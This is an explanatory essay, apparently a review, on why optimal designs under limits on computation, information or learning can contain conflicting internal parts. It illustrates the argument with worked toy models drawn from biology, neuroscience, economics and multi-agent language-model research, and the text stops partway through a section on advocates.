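# Why a well-designed mind might contain conflicting agents or modules

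## Why internal conflict looks like a defect

Internal conflict occurs when parts of one mind push towards incompatible actions, as when a smoker wants both to quit and to have a cigarette. Plato compared the soul to a charioteer with two badly matched horses, and Freud divided the mind into ego, superego and id. *The modular mind and psychiatry* (Ilie and Jaeggi, 2025) connects both pictures to present-day psychiatry, where some patients waver for days over whether to stay in treatment. Biologists, economists and computer scientists study similar conflicts in animals, in models of choice and in software.

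Internal conflict is puzzling when minds are viewed as designs. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, the philosopher David Spurrett quotes the evolutionary biologist David Haig, who imagines a "fitness maximizing computer". It would calculate the expected payoff of every option and take the highest, so it is unclear why some decisions should be harder than others. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, likewise begin with the concern that internal conflict "appears maladaptive relative to a seamless decision-making process". But they and others argue that conflict can be part of the best design when computation, information or learning time is limited, or when a mind has to persuade other minds.

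### Terms

An agent is a system, or part of one, whose choices an observer can usefully describe as pursuing a goal. This definition doesn't specify how the agent works internally. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* likewise treats an agent as a physical entity viewed in terms of its perceptions and actions, whether or not it thinks.

A module is a part of a mind that does a specific job, such as recognizing faces, with limited access to what other parts know. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who brought the idea into cognitive science in 1983, held that the rest of the mind does not affect the work inside a module. Ilie and Jaeggi side with later researchers who think this isolation is a matter of degree. On this view, a module may have access to a wide range of information but process only the kind that fits its job.

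A subagent is a part of a larger agent that an observer can itself describe as pursuing a goal. Such descriptions are easy to produce. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that one can split a given agent, on paper, into any number of distinct subagents whose beliefs combine into the beliefs of the whole. Spurrett applies a stricter test, under which conflicting subagents must have incompatible preferences about what the whole does and some means of acting on them. Some writers reject talk of subagents. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* argues that a torn person is one agent with conflicting interests, which cannot have utility functions of their own. In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs thinks that whether a person is one self or many depends on whether "self"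 means a persona that emerges from mental processes or the substrate underneath them. Spurrett's test is the useful one for questions of design because it concerns what the parts do rather than which of them count as selves.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always chooses the option with the higher number, or the higher average number when there is risk. Several theorems link consistent choice to having such a function. Fitness plays a similar role in biology. In the Edge interview *Genomic Imprinting*, Haig compares maximising fitness to maximising utility.

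Arbitration is the rule that turns the parts' competing recommendations into one action. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* lists what a good rule needs. The most strongly supported action should win, all else being equal. Only one action should run at a time, without interference from the losing actions, and switches between actions should be clean. None of this requires a supervisor, because a single action can emerge from competition between parallel channels, as *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* points out.

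### The argument for unity

We can compare a mind made of conflicting parts with a single maximiser, an agent that has the same senses and resources but only one utility function. The case for the maximiser has four steps.

1. Whatever the parts know, and whatever signals they exchange, comes from information that the whole mind has.
2. The single maximiser has the same information, so it can work out what the committee would do in any situation and do exactly that. It need never do worse.
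3. Wherever the committee's action scores lower than another available action, the maximiser can take the better one.
4. The maximiser therefore does at least as well everywhere, and better wherever the committee wastes something.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove a version of the second step for teams of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. The messages derive from C, so they can lose information about Y but cannot add any. Whatever rule the team uses to get from M to an answer, a single agent that holds C can generate the same messages, apply the same rule and make mistakes equally often. The single agent can therefore match the team's best rule and may have better ones, so its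 lowest achievable error rate, P(C), cannot exceed the team's, P(M).

Tran and Kiela also compared single models with several kinds of team on questions that take several steps to answer. They gave each the same allowance of reasoning text, counted in tokens (short chunks of words). With 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0 per cent correct over four models and two question sets, and the best kind of team, a pair of debaters, averaged 38.0. With 100 tokens, the debaters averaged 37.0 and single models 29.0, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the models produced no useful reasoning at that length. The members of these teams all shared one goal, so the experiment helps show what is lost by passing messages, but not what happens when goals differ.

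### A hungry and thirsty animal

Aristotle wondered whether a man equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the man with a donkey, and the puzzle became known as Buridan's ass. An animal stuck this way would waste time it could spend eating or drinking.

An animal has food five steps to its left and water five steps to its right. Each step uses 1 unit of energy, and reaching either resource is worth 20. Its hunger and thirst are equally strong, and when they tie, the next step goes to whichever drive did not control the last one. The animal therefore alternates between stepping left and stepping right. After 15 steps it has used 15 units and gained nothing, for a score of −15. A single agent maximising its score over the whole trip would instead walk five steps to the food and ten back to the water, gaining 40 units and using 15, for a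 score of 25. Going to the water first also scores 25, so the agent could choose the order by coin toss without lowering its score.

Real animals with competing needs do better than an animal that dithers between them. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which mice kept short of both food and water chose between two equally accessible spouts, with the first lick determining which reward they received. Over 22 sessions, 15 mice took long runs of one reward and then switched suddenly. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Their last choice predicted the next one better than the size of the two needs did.

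The loss of 40 units in the example comes from the tie-breaking rule. A mouse with two competing drives would reach both food and water if the rule favoured carrying on with the current task. The argument for unity still holds, since a maximiser could copy the mouse's behaviour, but the disadvantage of having rival drives is smaller.

### What the argument takes for granted

All four steps depend on the premise that unity requires no extra computation, information or learning. Most of the serious arguments for conflict are objections to this premise.

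Computation is the most obvious constraint. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant, but choosing takes time, and Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. They mention a chess program that picks the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. They propose judging programs instead of single actions. Bounded optimality means being the best design among those that fit given limits on computation, memory or information. In their version, a program is boundedly optimal if it does best in a given environment out of all the programs a given machine can run. The machine may be able to run a committee but not a maximiser that first works out what the committee would do and then searches for something better, because the maximiser needs all of the committee's computation plus more for the search.

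Tran and Kiela's proof has the same limit. Their single agent matches the team by generating the team's messages, in effect running the team inside itself. The proof therefore establishes what an agent can achieve with given information, but not how the best agent is built. It also assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it is given. Tran and Kiela show that when long or noisy material degrades that use, the inequality no longer guarantees the single agent's advantage, and a well-organised team may do better. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) finds that one model can play every part in a team of copies of itself, with comparable results at lower cost, but cannot fully simulate a team of different models.

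Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that consistent choice requires the brain to represent values precisely, which uses metabolic energy, so the best trade-off between consistency and energy use leaves some inconsistency. A maximiser also needs a common scale for comparing very different goods. Haig raised this difficulty in a 2005 lecture, according to Azara Blog's *Genomic Conflict and the Divided Self* (2005). Instinct, culture and reason may each supply an answer to a question such as whether to be unfaithful, but the answers come in different "currencies". An agent that doesn't know how to convert between them has to learn, perhaps from a small number of damaging trials.

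### Kinds of conflict

A conflict of verdict arises when parts share a goal but recommend different actions because their estimates differ. Spurrett classes conflicts between habit and planning as this kind. Habit is faster and takes less computation than planning, and each makes its own typical errors, but they don't have separate goals. Better information can end such a conflict by bringing their estimates into agreement.

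Parts have a conflict of aim when they pursue different goals, and sharing information does not end it. The economists Thaler and Shefrin modelled a person as a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, who can agree on every fact about a second drink and still disagree over whether to have it. But parts that work in opposite directions can still share an aim. Spurrett gives the example of temperature sensing, in which some receptors respond to heat and others to cold. Both serve the animal's single interest in staying within a temperature range.

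What a mind says can also differ from what it does. The psychologist Robert Kurzban explains hypocrisy by suggesting that the modules behind a person's speech may have little access to the modules behind their conduct. This can happen without any struggle over the action. These kinds of conflict can occur together, as in Plato's story of Leontius, who loathed the sight of a pile of corpses but longed to look at it, and finally looked while shouting abuse at his own eyes.

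### Genes with different interests

Even a real conflict of aims might not be part of a good design. Haig's best-known explanation for such conflict starts from genes. People inherit most genes in two copies, one from each parent. Genomic imprinting marks some genes in the egg or sperm, so that their activity in the offspring depends on which parent they came from. Selection can then act differently on maternal and paternal copies within one body.

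Spurrett retells Haig's example of Bob, who has a half-sibling, Maddy, by the same mother. Suppose an act lowers Bob's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises Maddy's by 3. A gene from Bob's mother has a one-in-two chance of being in Maddy too, so its expected return is 1.5 and selection on maternal genes favours the act. Genes from Bob's father are absent from Maddy, so their return is zero. A gene with no mark of which parent it came from has a one-in-four chance of being in Maddy, so its expected return is 0.75, less than the 1 unit Bob loses. If Bob loses C and Maddy gains B, the two halves of Bob's genome conflict whenever B > 2C > 0.

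In mice, genes from the father and mother conflict over the foetus's growth. The active copy of the gene Igf2 comes from the father and produces a substance that makes the foetus grow. The active copy of Igf2r comes from the mother and produces a substance that breaks the first one down. The effects largely cancel, yet the body has to make both substances. The biologist Robert Trivers extends the idea to the mind: "We literally have a paternal self and a maternal self".

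Spurrett objects to that step. Even if paternal genes make an infant cry more and maternal genes make it cry less, the infant ends up with one definite tendency to cry, just as it has one definite body size. Opposing genetic effects on how a motivational system develops do not by themselves create conflict within that system. Spurrett does allow that imprinting could alter the balance between brain systems that exist for other reasons. In experiments with mouse embryos of mixed cells, cells with only paternal genes contributed more to the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger and other drives, while cells with only maternal genes contributed more to the cortex. Haig wrote in 2006 that too little was known about this for anything but "wild speculations". There is good evidence for genetic conflict over growth, but little evidence that such conflict causes inner struggle.

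On this explanation, there is no single purpose for the conflict to serve. Livnat and Pippenger, by contrast, claim that conflict can arise even when selection acts only on the whole.

### Leftovers

Conflict may also be a leftover that natural selection has not removed. In Azara Blog's account of the lecture, Haig noted that natural selection fits organisms to past environments, can work only with existing genetic variation, and has little effect where the pressure is weak. Ilie and Jaeggi describe human abilities as older mechanisms that evolution duplicated and put to new uses; the ability to read other people's intentions, for instance, builds on gaze detection. Old and new systems that arose this way could easily interfere with each other. Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* also describes the brain as a machine of conflicting parts, but presents the overlap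 as a strength.

Calling internal conflict an evolutionary leftover is a weak explanation because it fits almost any conflict after the fact. Spurrett cannot say whether separate receptors for heat and cold are sensible engineering or a makeshift solution that selection never replaced. Someone can use a mathematical model to rule out history as the reason for a conflict by stating a limit, comparing every design that fits within it, and showing that the best one has conflicting parts.

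### Three questions for each case

- What do the parts disagree about? They may differ over an estimate or over a goal, or they may only produce words that do not match the deeds.
- What does the conflict buy? A saving in computation, information or learning time would count as a benefit, and so would success in persuading others. If there is no benefit, genetic conflict and leftovers become the likelier explanations.
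- Would the conflict survive if the limit were lifted? Conflict that only saves computation loses its purpose once computation is plentiful, although a system may keep it out of inertia. Parts with different ultimate goals could go on disagreeing however capable the system became.

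## Decision circuits with limited computation

Genes with different interests can build opposing parts into one body, but Livnat and Pippenger argue that a mind can contain conflict even without such genes. They analysed mathematically how decision-making systems perform when each serves a single purpose under physiological limits, and found that the best system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. "Best" here means boundedly optimal. Russell and Subramanian point out that, by definition, some program always meets this standard.

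The example below, which is not from Livnat and Pippenger's paper, illustrates how limits on computation can produce conflict. It is much smaller than a brain so that a reader can check every permitted design.

### A scavenger with two detectors

A scavenger smells meat at one of four equally common strengths, from 0 to 3, then either walks towards the source or stays where it is. Walking reduces its payoff by 1 unit. At strength 0 there is no carcass. At strengths 1, 2 and 3 there is one, worth 4 units. At strength 3 the kill is so fresh that a predator is still beside it, and the scavenger's injuries reduce the payoff by another 13. Going therefore yields −1, 3, 3 and −10 at the four strengths, and staying always yields 0. An ideal animal would go only at strengths 1 and 2, for a total of 6 across the four strengths.

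Each of the animal's detectors can only compare the smell with one cut-off and signal "go" on one side of it, which allows eight rules.

| When the detector signals "go" | Total if it alone controls the animal |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | 5 |
| Below 2 | 2 |
| Never | 0 |
| Below 1 | −1 |
| 1 or more | −4 |
| Always | −5 |
| 2 or more | −7 |
| 3 | −10 |

No single detector reaches 6, because the good smells lie in the middle of the range and one cut-off cannot exclude both ends.

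Now suppose the brain has two detectors and a junction. One kind of junction sends the animal off when both detectors signal "go", and the other kind when at least one does. There are 36 possible pairs, counting pairs of identical detectors, and two kinds of junction, which makes 72 designs.

To score 6, the animal must go at strengths 1 and 2 and stay home at 0 and 3. If the junction requires only one signal, neither detector may signal at 0 or 3. The only rule in the table that allows this is "never", and with two such detectors the animal would always stay home. If the junction requires both signals, each detector must signal at both 1 and 2. The rules "always", "1 or more" and "below 3" all do that, but only the last two together exclude both 0 and 3. So exactly one of the 72 designs scores 6, and the others score at most 5.

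Here, a part is selfish if its signal is the best one for a score that leaves out something the whole animal gains or loses. Two parts conflict if their scores favour opposite actions in some situation. The "1 or more" detector is selfish because its rule is the best one for a score that counts food and walking but ignores injury. The "below 3" detector does as well as any for a score that counts only injury. At strength 3, the first score favours going by 3 units, and the second favours staying by 13. Sharing information would not end this conflict of aims, since both detectors already receive the same smell.

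Used alone, the food detector loses 4 units and ranks fifth of the eight rules. Two copies of the best single detector, "below 3", score only 5, because both signal "go" at strength 0, when there is nothing to eat. The food detector corrects that mistake, and the danger detector prevents the far worse one that the food detector would make. An engineer who chose each detector by how well it served the animal alone would never choose the best pair.

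### Selection on the whole animal

Suppose these animals reproduce asexually and leave offspring in proportion to their total scores. One lineage has the conflicting pair and another has two "below 3" detectors. If they start with equal numbers, the first lineage outnumbers the second by about six to one after ten generations, since 1.2 to the tenth power is about 6.2. The winning animals contain parts with opposed aims, even though selection acted only on whole animals and no gene gained at the expense of another in the same body.

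Livnat and Pippenger also conclude that a shortage of computation can produce opposed drives. If so, a biologist who finds such drives in an animal needs separate evidence about the genes before inferring genetic conflict. The drives would be evidence of genetic conflict by themselves only if they couldn't arise unless selection favoured some parts over others.

### Whether the parts are really selfish

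The scavenger's detectors can also be described as teammates. If we hold the danger detector's rule fixed, the food detector's rule that gives the whole animal the highest score is "1 or more". If we hold the food detector's rule fixed, the best rule for the danger detector is "below 3". Each part does what best serves the animal, given what the other part does. This is true of every optimal system, because if changing one part's rule could raise the total score, the system would not be optimal. So when the parts of an optimal system can be described as selfish, they can also be described as perfect team members.

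The labels on the signals are also partly a matter of choice. An engineer could reverse the danger detector so that it signals at strength 3, and build a junction that sends the animal off when the food detector signals and the danger detector does not. The animal would behave as before, but the danger detector's signal would now look like an alarm instead of permission.

Each detector responds to the same things however it is described. The food detector treats strengths 2 and 3 alike, so it cannot detect a predator, and the danger detector treats 0 and 1 alike, so it cannot detect an absence of food. If the danger detector broke and always signalled "go", the food detector would lead the animal to the predator and the total would fall to −4. A part that pursued the animal's overall score, and could change its own rule, would instead switch to "below 3" and earn 5.

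But a fixed detector does not pursue food either, since it would go on signalling if the carcasses disappeared and something else began to smell of meat. Calling it an agent adds little once its cut-off is known. By Spurrett's test for subagents, the detectors have the means to act on preferences, since either can keep the animal at home, but it is doubtful that they have any. Calling a part an agent is more useful when it adjusts its behaviour to keep reaching the same goal, as a learner rewarded for meeting only one need would. Livnat and Pippenger's result is strongest as a claim about structure, namely that the best system with limited computation can have parts whose signals fit opposed goals. Whether those parts have goals in any richer sense depends on how they can adjust when conditions change.

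### How common such conflict might be

Livnat and Pippenger claim that an optimal system *can* contain conflict. One valid example is enough to establish this and to refute the view that conflict is always a design fault. It does not show how often the best design contains conflict.

How many detectors the scavenger needs depends on which smells are worth approaching. Each of the four smells can be good or bad, which gives sixteen possible patterns. A single detector handles eight of them perfectly, including the one in which every carcass is safe. Six patterns require two different detectors. In three of these, the good smells lie between bad ones, as in the example, and each detector has to block approaches that the other would allow. In the other three, the bad smells lie in the middle, and the detectors work more like specialists, each finding good smells that the other misses. The last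 two patterns alternate between good and bad, and no pair of detectors joined by either junction can handle them perfectly. This count does not predict anything about real animals, which may meet some patterns far more often than others.

An animal facing one of the alternating patterns would make the same error every time it met the same smell. Livnat and Pippenger studied such errors in a follow-up paper, *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* (2008). They define a systematic mistake as one that is repeatable and predictable within an organism and does not come from uncertainty or missing information. They modelled networks of many components, analogous to neurons, and found that for almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, the best possible network makes systematic mistakes.

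Suppose an animal sees six yes-or-no cues and must choose between two actions. There are 64 combinations of cues, and a task specifies the right action for each, so there are 2^64 possible tasks, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Suppose it chooses using a network of five components, each of which reads two signals, from the cues or from earlier components, and combines them in one of 16 ways. There are 16^5 × (6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 10)^2 such networks, slightly fewer than 10^15. That is more than 19,000 tasks for every network, and each network is exactly right for only one task. So on nearly all tasks, even the best network chooses the wrong action for at least one combination of cues, and does so every time that combination appears.

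This result is much more general than the one about conflict, but "almost all tasks" gives equal weight to every possible list of right answers, and most such lists have no pattern. The tasks that animals face usually have some regularity, such as that more food is better than less, and small networks can exploit it. A systematic mistake also doesn't imply conflict. A scavenger with a single "below 3" detector makes such a mistake whenever it sets off at strength 0, even though it has no second part for the detector to conflict with. The follow-up makes it likely that limited minds will fall short of consistent choice, but it doesn't show that their parts will have opposed aims.

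### What happens as computation grows

If a detector can have two cut-offs, it can signal "go" only at strengths 1 and 2. A single detector then scores 6, so the animal no longer needs a conflicting pair. On a fixed task, enough extra computation removes this reason for conflict.

The old pair still scores 6, so selection would not favor replacing it with the new detector unless the new one needed fewer resources to run. The replacement may not remove the conflict either. The new detector also makes two comparisons, one to rule out smells too weak to indicate food and one to rule out smells strong enough to indicate danger. An observer who looked inside it could describe the same opposition, now within one part. Whether the conflict has gone or only moved depends on where the observer draws the boundaries of the parts.

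Another way to use more computation is to store the right action for every situation in a table. The scavenger's table would have four entries and no opposed comparisons, but with 30 yes-or-no cues, the animal would need more than a billion entries. Networks have a similar problem. Each added cue squares the number of possible tasks, and a network needs almost twice as many components to handle nearly all of them. A mind could eventually do without this kind of conflict if its computation grew while its tasks stayed the same. If it took on harder tasks as it grew, it could remain limited indefinitely, although the counting argument doesn't show whether its best design would contain opposed parts or simply make mistakes.

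### Protection against damage

Disagreement also has benefits that do not depend on limited computation. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two designs in populations that accumulate harmful mutations. In the modular design, two advisory modules recommend actions independently, and a third module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference action. In the unitary design, all three modules connect directly, and a mutation in any of them affects what the agent does.

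Suppose an agent with the modular design should store 10 units of food. The first adviser recommends 10. One mutation has shifted the second adviser's recommendation to 14, and another has shifted the third module's reference to 11. The agent still stores 10 units despite both mutations, because 10 is closer to 11 than 14 is.

Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment the modular population has a higher long-run growth rate than the unitary one, even if its design uses no less energy. Much of the modular population then has internal conflict, but only a trivial fraction of agents behave differently as a result. The advisers in an agent without mutations would agree, so the conflict here is damage that the design tolerates. The advantage depends a good deal on the assumption that every mutation harms a unitary agent. Spare copies of important components could protect a unitary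 circuit too, which would narrow the gap.

Disagreement has a separate benefit when the environment fluctuates in ways that agents cannot detect. If every agent holds the same correct model, they all fail together when conditions change. When advisers disagree, agents in the same situation act differently, and some may happen to suit the new conditions. This helps the population grow in the long run, but many individuals act wrongly as a result. The unitary design can respond to finer differences in the environment, but Bisin and Iantchev show that the modular design does better if its precision is above a critical level. Faster computation alone would not remove either benefit, because parts could still break and changes could still go unnoticed.

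### Groups whose members want different things

Research on animal groups has tested whether conflicting aims can improve a joint decision. Conradt, List and Roper (2013), in *Swarm intelligence*, modelled a group choosing between two options, such as two migration routes. Each option may be productive or unproductive, and every animal gains at least 1 unit if the group picks a productive one. Some animals gain an extra amount g, less than 1, if that productive option is A, and others gain it if it is B. The animals therefore share the larger goal of picking a productive option but disagree about which productive option is better.

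Each animal judges whether each of two options, A and B, is productive, and each judgement is correct with probability q. An animal that prefers A chooses A unless it believes that only B is productive. If only A is productive, the animal errs only when it misjudges both options, so it chooses correctly with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If only B is productive, it must judge both options correctly, which happens with probability q². When q is 0.8, these probabilities are 96 and 64 per cent. For an animal that prefers B, they are reversed.

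The table applies these formulas to three animals that decide by majority vote, with q still at 0.8. It covers the two cases in which exactly one option is productive and treats them as equally common.

| Group | Right when only A is productive | Right when only B is productive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that prefer A | 99.5% | 70.5% | 85.0% |
| Three with no preference | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
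| Two that prefer A, one that prefers B | 97.1% | 85.2% | 91.1% |

Three animals that prefer A tend to make the same mistake when only B is productive. An animal that prefers B rarely makes that mistake, so its vote often corrects theirs. In this case the mixed group also does slightly better than three neutral animals. Conradt and colleagues attribute the mixed group's advantage to less correlated errors, and found that animals without conflict often made surprisingly poor decisions together.

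The improvement can benefit even the majority. If each option is productive half the time and g is below about 0.59, two animals that prefer A do better when the third voter prefers B than when it also prefers A. Above that value, the extra accuracy no longer makes up for losing their preferred option more often. The model also assumes that the animals share a large goal, and Conradt and colleagues see no advantage in sharing information without one. For the argument to apply to a mind, the mind's parts must make partly independent errors. The scavenger's two detectors receive the same smell, so a misleading smell would mislead both.

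Brush, Krakauer and Flack reached a related result with a different model in *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* (2018). The model draws on earlier work on how a group of monkeys establishes who has power. In its first phase, pairs of individuals gather information about their fighting abilities and decide which of them is dominant. Each individual adds noisy evidence to a running total that gradually decays, as in models of how neurons reach decisions, but the individuals are also players in a game, with their own interests. In the second phase, the model combines the pairs' decisions into a power structure for the whole group. Brush and colleagues measured accuracy by how much this structure reveals about the individuals' true fighting abilities. They found that conflicts of interest could improve accuracy, to the benefit of every member.

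The improvement comes from delay. The news site Inverse quotes the researchers as saying that stronger conflicts make the components "more stubborn", which lengthens decisions and on average improves the information the group combines. Suppose the stronger of two monkeys wins each bout with probability 0.6. A verdict after one bout is right 60 per cent of the time. If the verdict goes to whoever wins most of the bouts, it is right 68 per cent of the time after five bouts and 75 per cent after eleven. Waiting also has drawbacks, and Brush and colleagues found that changing their severity produces different power structures.

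The monkeys' conflicts are easier to accept as real than those between the scavenger's detectors, because each monkey has its own body and offspring. But this also makes the model weaker evidence about a mind built for one purpose. Natural selection acts on individual monkeys as well as on any benefit to the group, so good design isn't needed to explain their conflicts. A designer who wanted only the accuracy could instead build cooperative parts that collect more evidence before deciding.

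## Brain systems that hold different information

Parts of a mind that share a goal can pool their information. Pooling fails when one part has information that another lacks and would be worse off if the other acted on it. Extra computation does not help, because the other part still lacks access to the information. Economists have long studied this situation in firms and governments, and some have used the same mathematics to model the brain.

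### The principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, sets rules for another, the agent, who knows more and wants something different. ("Agent" here has the narrower meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf.) The problem requires both differences, because the principal could leave every decision to an agent who shared its goal, and could give orders if it had the agent's information.

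Jimenez-Gomez (2023), in *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain*, describes a school where teachers know their students but have an incentive to inflate grades. If the head lets the teachers decide, nearly everyone gets an A. If the head sets the grades alone, the teachers' knowledge isn't used. The head could instead allow each teacher five As. The teachers would still like to give more, but they will probably give the five to their best students. The cap will make some grades wrong, since some classes have eight excellent students and others have two.

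### A planner and a doer

In *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (2008), Brocas and Carrillo apply this reasoning to two brain systems. They set out the details in an early version of the model, presented in 2005. As in Thaler and Shefrin's model, one system is a planner and the other a doer. The planner corresponds to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the doer to the paralimbic cortex.

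A person lives for two periods and chooses how much to consume and how much to work in each. Consuming c units brings a benefit of θu(c), where θ is how much the person values consumption at the time. Each extra unit adds less benefit than the last. Working n units subtracts n from the benefit. In period 1 the doer maximises θ₁u(c₁) − n₁. The planner maximises the total for both periods, θ₁u(c₁) − n₁ + θ₂u(c₂) − n₂. The person can save or borrow at a positive interest rate. Only the doer has access to the current θ.

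If the planner also had access to θ, it would set consumption and work for each possible value. The person would work as much as possible in period 1, because savings earn interest, and would consume more when θ was high. This plan fails when the planner lacks access to θ, because the doer would always take the larger amount of consumption if it required no extra work. Brocas and Carrillo show that the planner should instead let the person consume more today only by working more today. In period 2 the planner needs no such rule, because no future remains for the two systems to disagree about.

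The example below, which is not from their paper, shows what the planner loses. Suppose θ is 4 on ordinary days and 11 on days of great need, and the two are equally common. The benefit of consumption is θ times the square root of the amount consumed, and nobody can work more than 12 units a day. Interest is 25 per cent, so each unit saved today reduces later work by 1.25 units, and each unit borrowed increases it by 1.25. The planner's score is today's benefit minus today's work, plus any reduction in later work or minus any increase.

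| The planner's rule | Ordinary day | Day of great need | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control, with access to θ | Consume 2.56, work 12 | Consume 19.36, work 12 | 16.7 |
| Doer chooses between two linked packages | Consume 4, work 4 | Consume 16, work 12 | 15.5 |
| One package for every day | Consume 9, work 12 | Consume 9, work 12 | 14.25 |
| Doer chooses between the two full-control packages | Consume 19.36, work 12 | Consume 19.36, work 12 | 11.8 |

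On an ordinary day, the doer gains 4 units from either linked package (8 − 4 or 16 − 12), so it has no reason to take the larger one. On a day of great need, it gains 32 from the larger package and 18 from the smaller. No other pair of packages gives the planner a higher average. But the person consumes too much and works too little on ordinary days, and consumes too little on days of need. With access to θ, the planner would recover the missing 1.2 units. The doer would still have the same aim, but that aim would no longer affect what the person did.

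Brocas and Carrillo also consider a doer that overvalues tempting goods. The best rule is then a cap on consumption, much like the limit on As.

The evidence for this picture is mixed. In 2005 Brocas and Carrillo said that neuroscience supported both the conflict and the limited access. They had no evidence yet for placing the planner above the doer or for assuming that the doer holds the private information, and the rule linking work to consumption depends on both assumptions. *Dual Process Theories in Behavioral Economics and Neuroeconomics* adds that cognitive scientists and philosophers now question the foundations of two-system accounts. The models are better evidence about what a divided brain should do than about how real brains divide the work.

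### Competing for the same energy

Brain systems can also conflict because they share limited resources. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a person who performs several tasks at once. Each system has private information about how much its task needs, and a coordinator divides the resources that neurons need to fire. The best rule caps what each system can have, and the cap falls as the others request more.

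Suppose a driver is talking to a passenger. Driving needs 8 units, talking needs 6, and only 10 are available. The loss from each task is the square of its shortfall. A coordinator that knew the needs would leave each task 2 units short, giving 6 to driving and 4 to talking, for a total loss of 8. If it had only the systems' requests and left each the same amount short of its request, the driving system could get 7 units by requesting 10.

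Under a simple capped rule, each system can have up to 5 units, plus any of the other's 5 that the other doesn't request. Driving and talking then get 5 each, and the loss rises to 10. But neither system can gain by exaggerating its needs, because its cap depends only on the other's request. If talking needed only 3 units, driving could have 7.

The model also predicts inertia, since a system that needed more in the past receives more now. When both tasks are simple enough, the supply is enough for both and performance can be flawless.

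### Why a designer would create different aims

Both models start with systems that already want different things. A designer could apparently avoid the trouble by giving every part the same aim.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why natural selection might not give animals all the knowledge they need to choose well. Mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but producing an animal born with knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take vastly more trial and error. Animals can't learn everything they need from experience either, since a famine may follow generations of plenty. Selection can therefore do better by making animals enjoy intermediate goods such as food, instead of relying on them to work out how eating affects reproduction.

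In their model, an animal accepts or rejects an option such as a meal. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1, and eating adds y, the animal's taste for food. The animal estimates that eating will change its chance of surviving to reproduce by δ, so it eats when y + δ is above zero. If its estimates are accurate on average whenever it thinks the two choices are equally good, the best value of y is zero and a taste for food serves no purpose. If it underestimates the benefit of eating in those close cases, y should be positive. Errors in other cases don't matter, because a small change in taste would not alter the choice.

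A taste for food gives the animal a second goal but need not cause conflict. SFU's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* describes a similar model in which the evolved taste reflects that food is good, while the individual knows where to find it. The taste and the knowledge together can produce the optimal choice. Conflict appears in Samuelson and Swinkels's model because the same taste has to work in situations where the animal's beliefs differ in reliability. A hunter can observe whether a trip looks dangerous, so the hunter's belief about the danger deserves a good deal of weight. A belief that food is plentiful enough to pass up a steak deserves less, because famine is always possible.

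In one of their numerical examples, the best push towards accepting is 1/8 in one situation and 3/8 in another, where the option is in plain view. Applied to steak, selection could set the pleasure of eating at 1/8 and add a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten. Someone who thinks eating will lower their chance of success by 0.3 would not go hunting but would eat a steak already on the table, though they would have been happier if they had never seen it.

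Samuelson and Swinkels regard this conflict as useful, not as an evolutionary error or a mismatch with modern life. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the animal processes all its information by one rule. They admit this is unrealistic, but argue that any real brain must use rules that are coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. The conflict is between a person's judgement and an urge, so it doesn't require two subagents.

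Jimenez-Gomez divides the mind into two systems and finds that a bias can make one system's information more useful to the other. The automatic system has information about how much the person would gain by breaking a social norm on a particular occasion, while the reflective system has information about how much the norm matters. The reflective system can exert self-control, which the automatic system treats as a sign of the norm's importance before it acts.

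If the reflective system compared the norm's importance with the average gain from cheating, its only estimate of that gain, it would use as much self-control as it could whenever the norm mattered more. The automatic system then couldn't tell a fairly important norm from a vital one. Jimenez-Gomez proves that a biased reflective system with a limited budget of self-control does better, because it has to save its effort for the norms that matter most. As the number of decisions grows, the outcome approaches the best possible one. The proof takes as given how the automatic system interprets self-control, so a brain with a better way of sending the same information might not need the bias.

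### Two advocates and one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give another reason for creating opposed aims in *Advocates*. Two partisans may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. Partisanship can also help people persuade others, but in this case the decision-maker benefits.

Suppose a decision-maker can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or change nothing. A search for evidence for either policy takes 12 units of effort and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The decision-maker adopts a policy if there is evidence for it and none for the other, and otherwise changes nothing. Pay can depend on the decision but not on the evidence, as when a client pays a lawyer only for winning.

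An investigator who is paid a fee if either policy wins will earn it 60 per cent of the time by searching one side. Searching both sides earns the fee only 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because exactly one search must succeed. The second search also costs another 12 units, so no fee can justify it. Paying for "no change" would not help, because the investigator could earn that money by doing nothing. After only one search, the decision-maker makes the same decision as after both searches just 40 per cent of the time.

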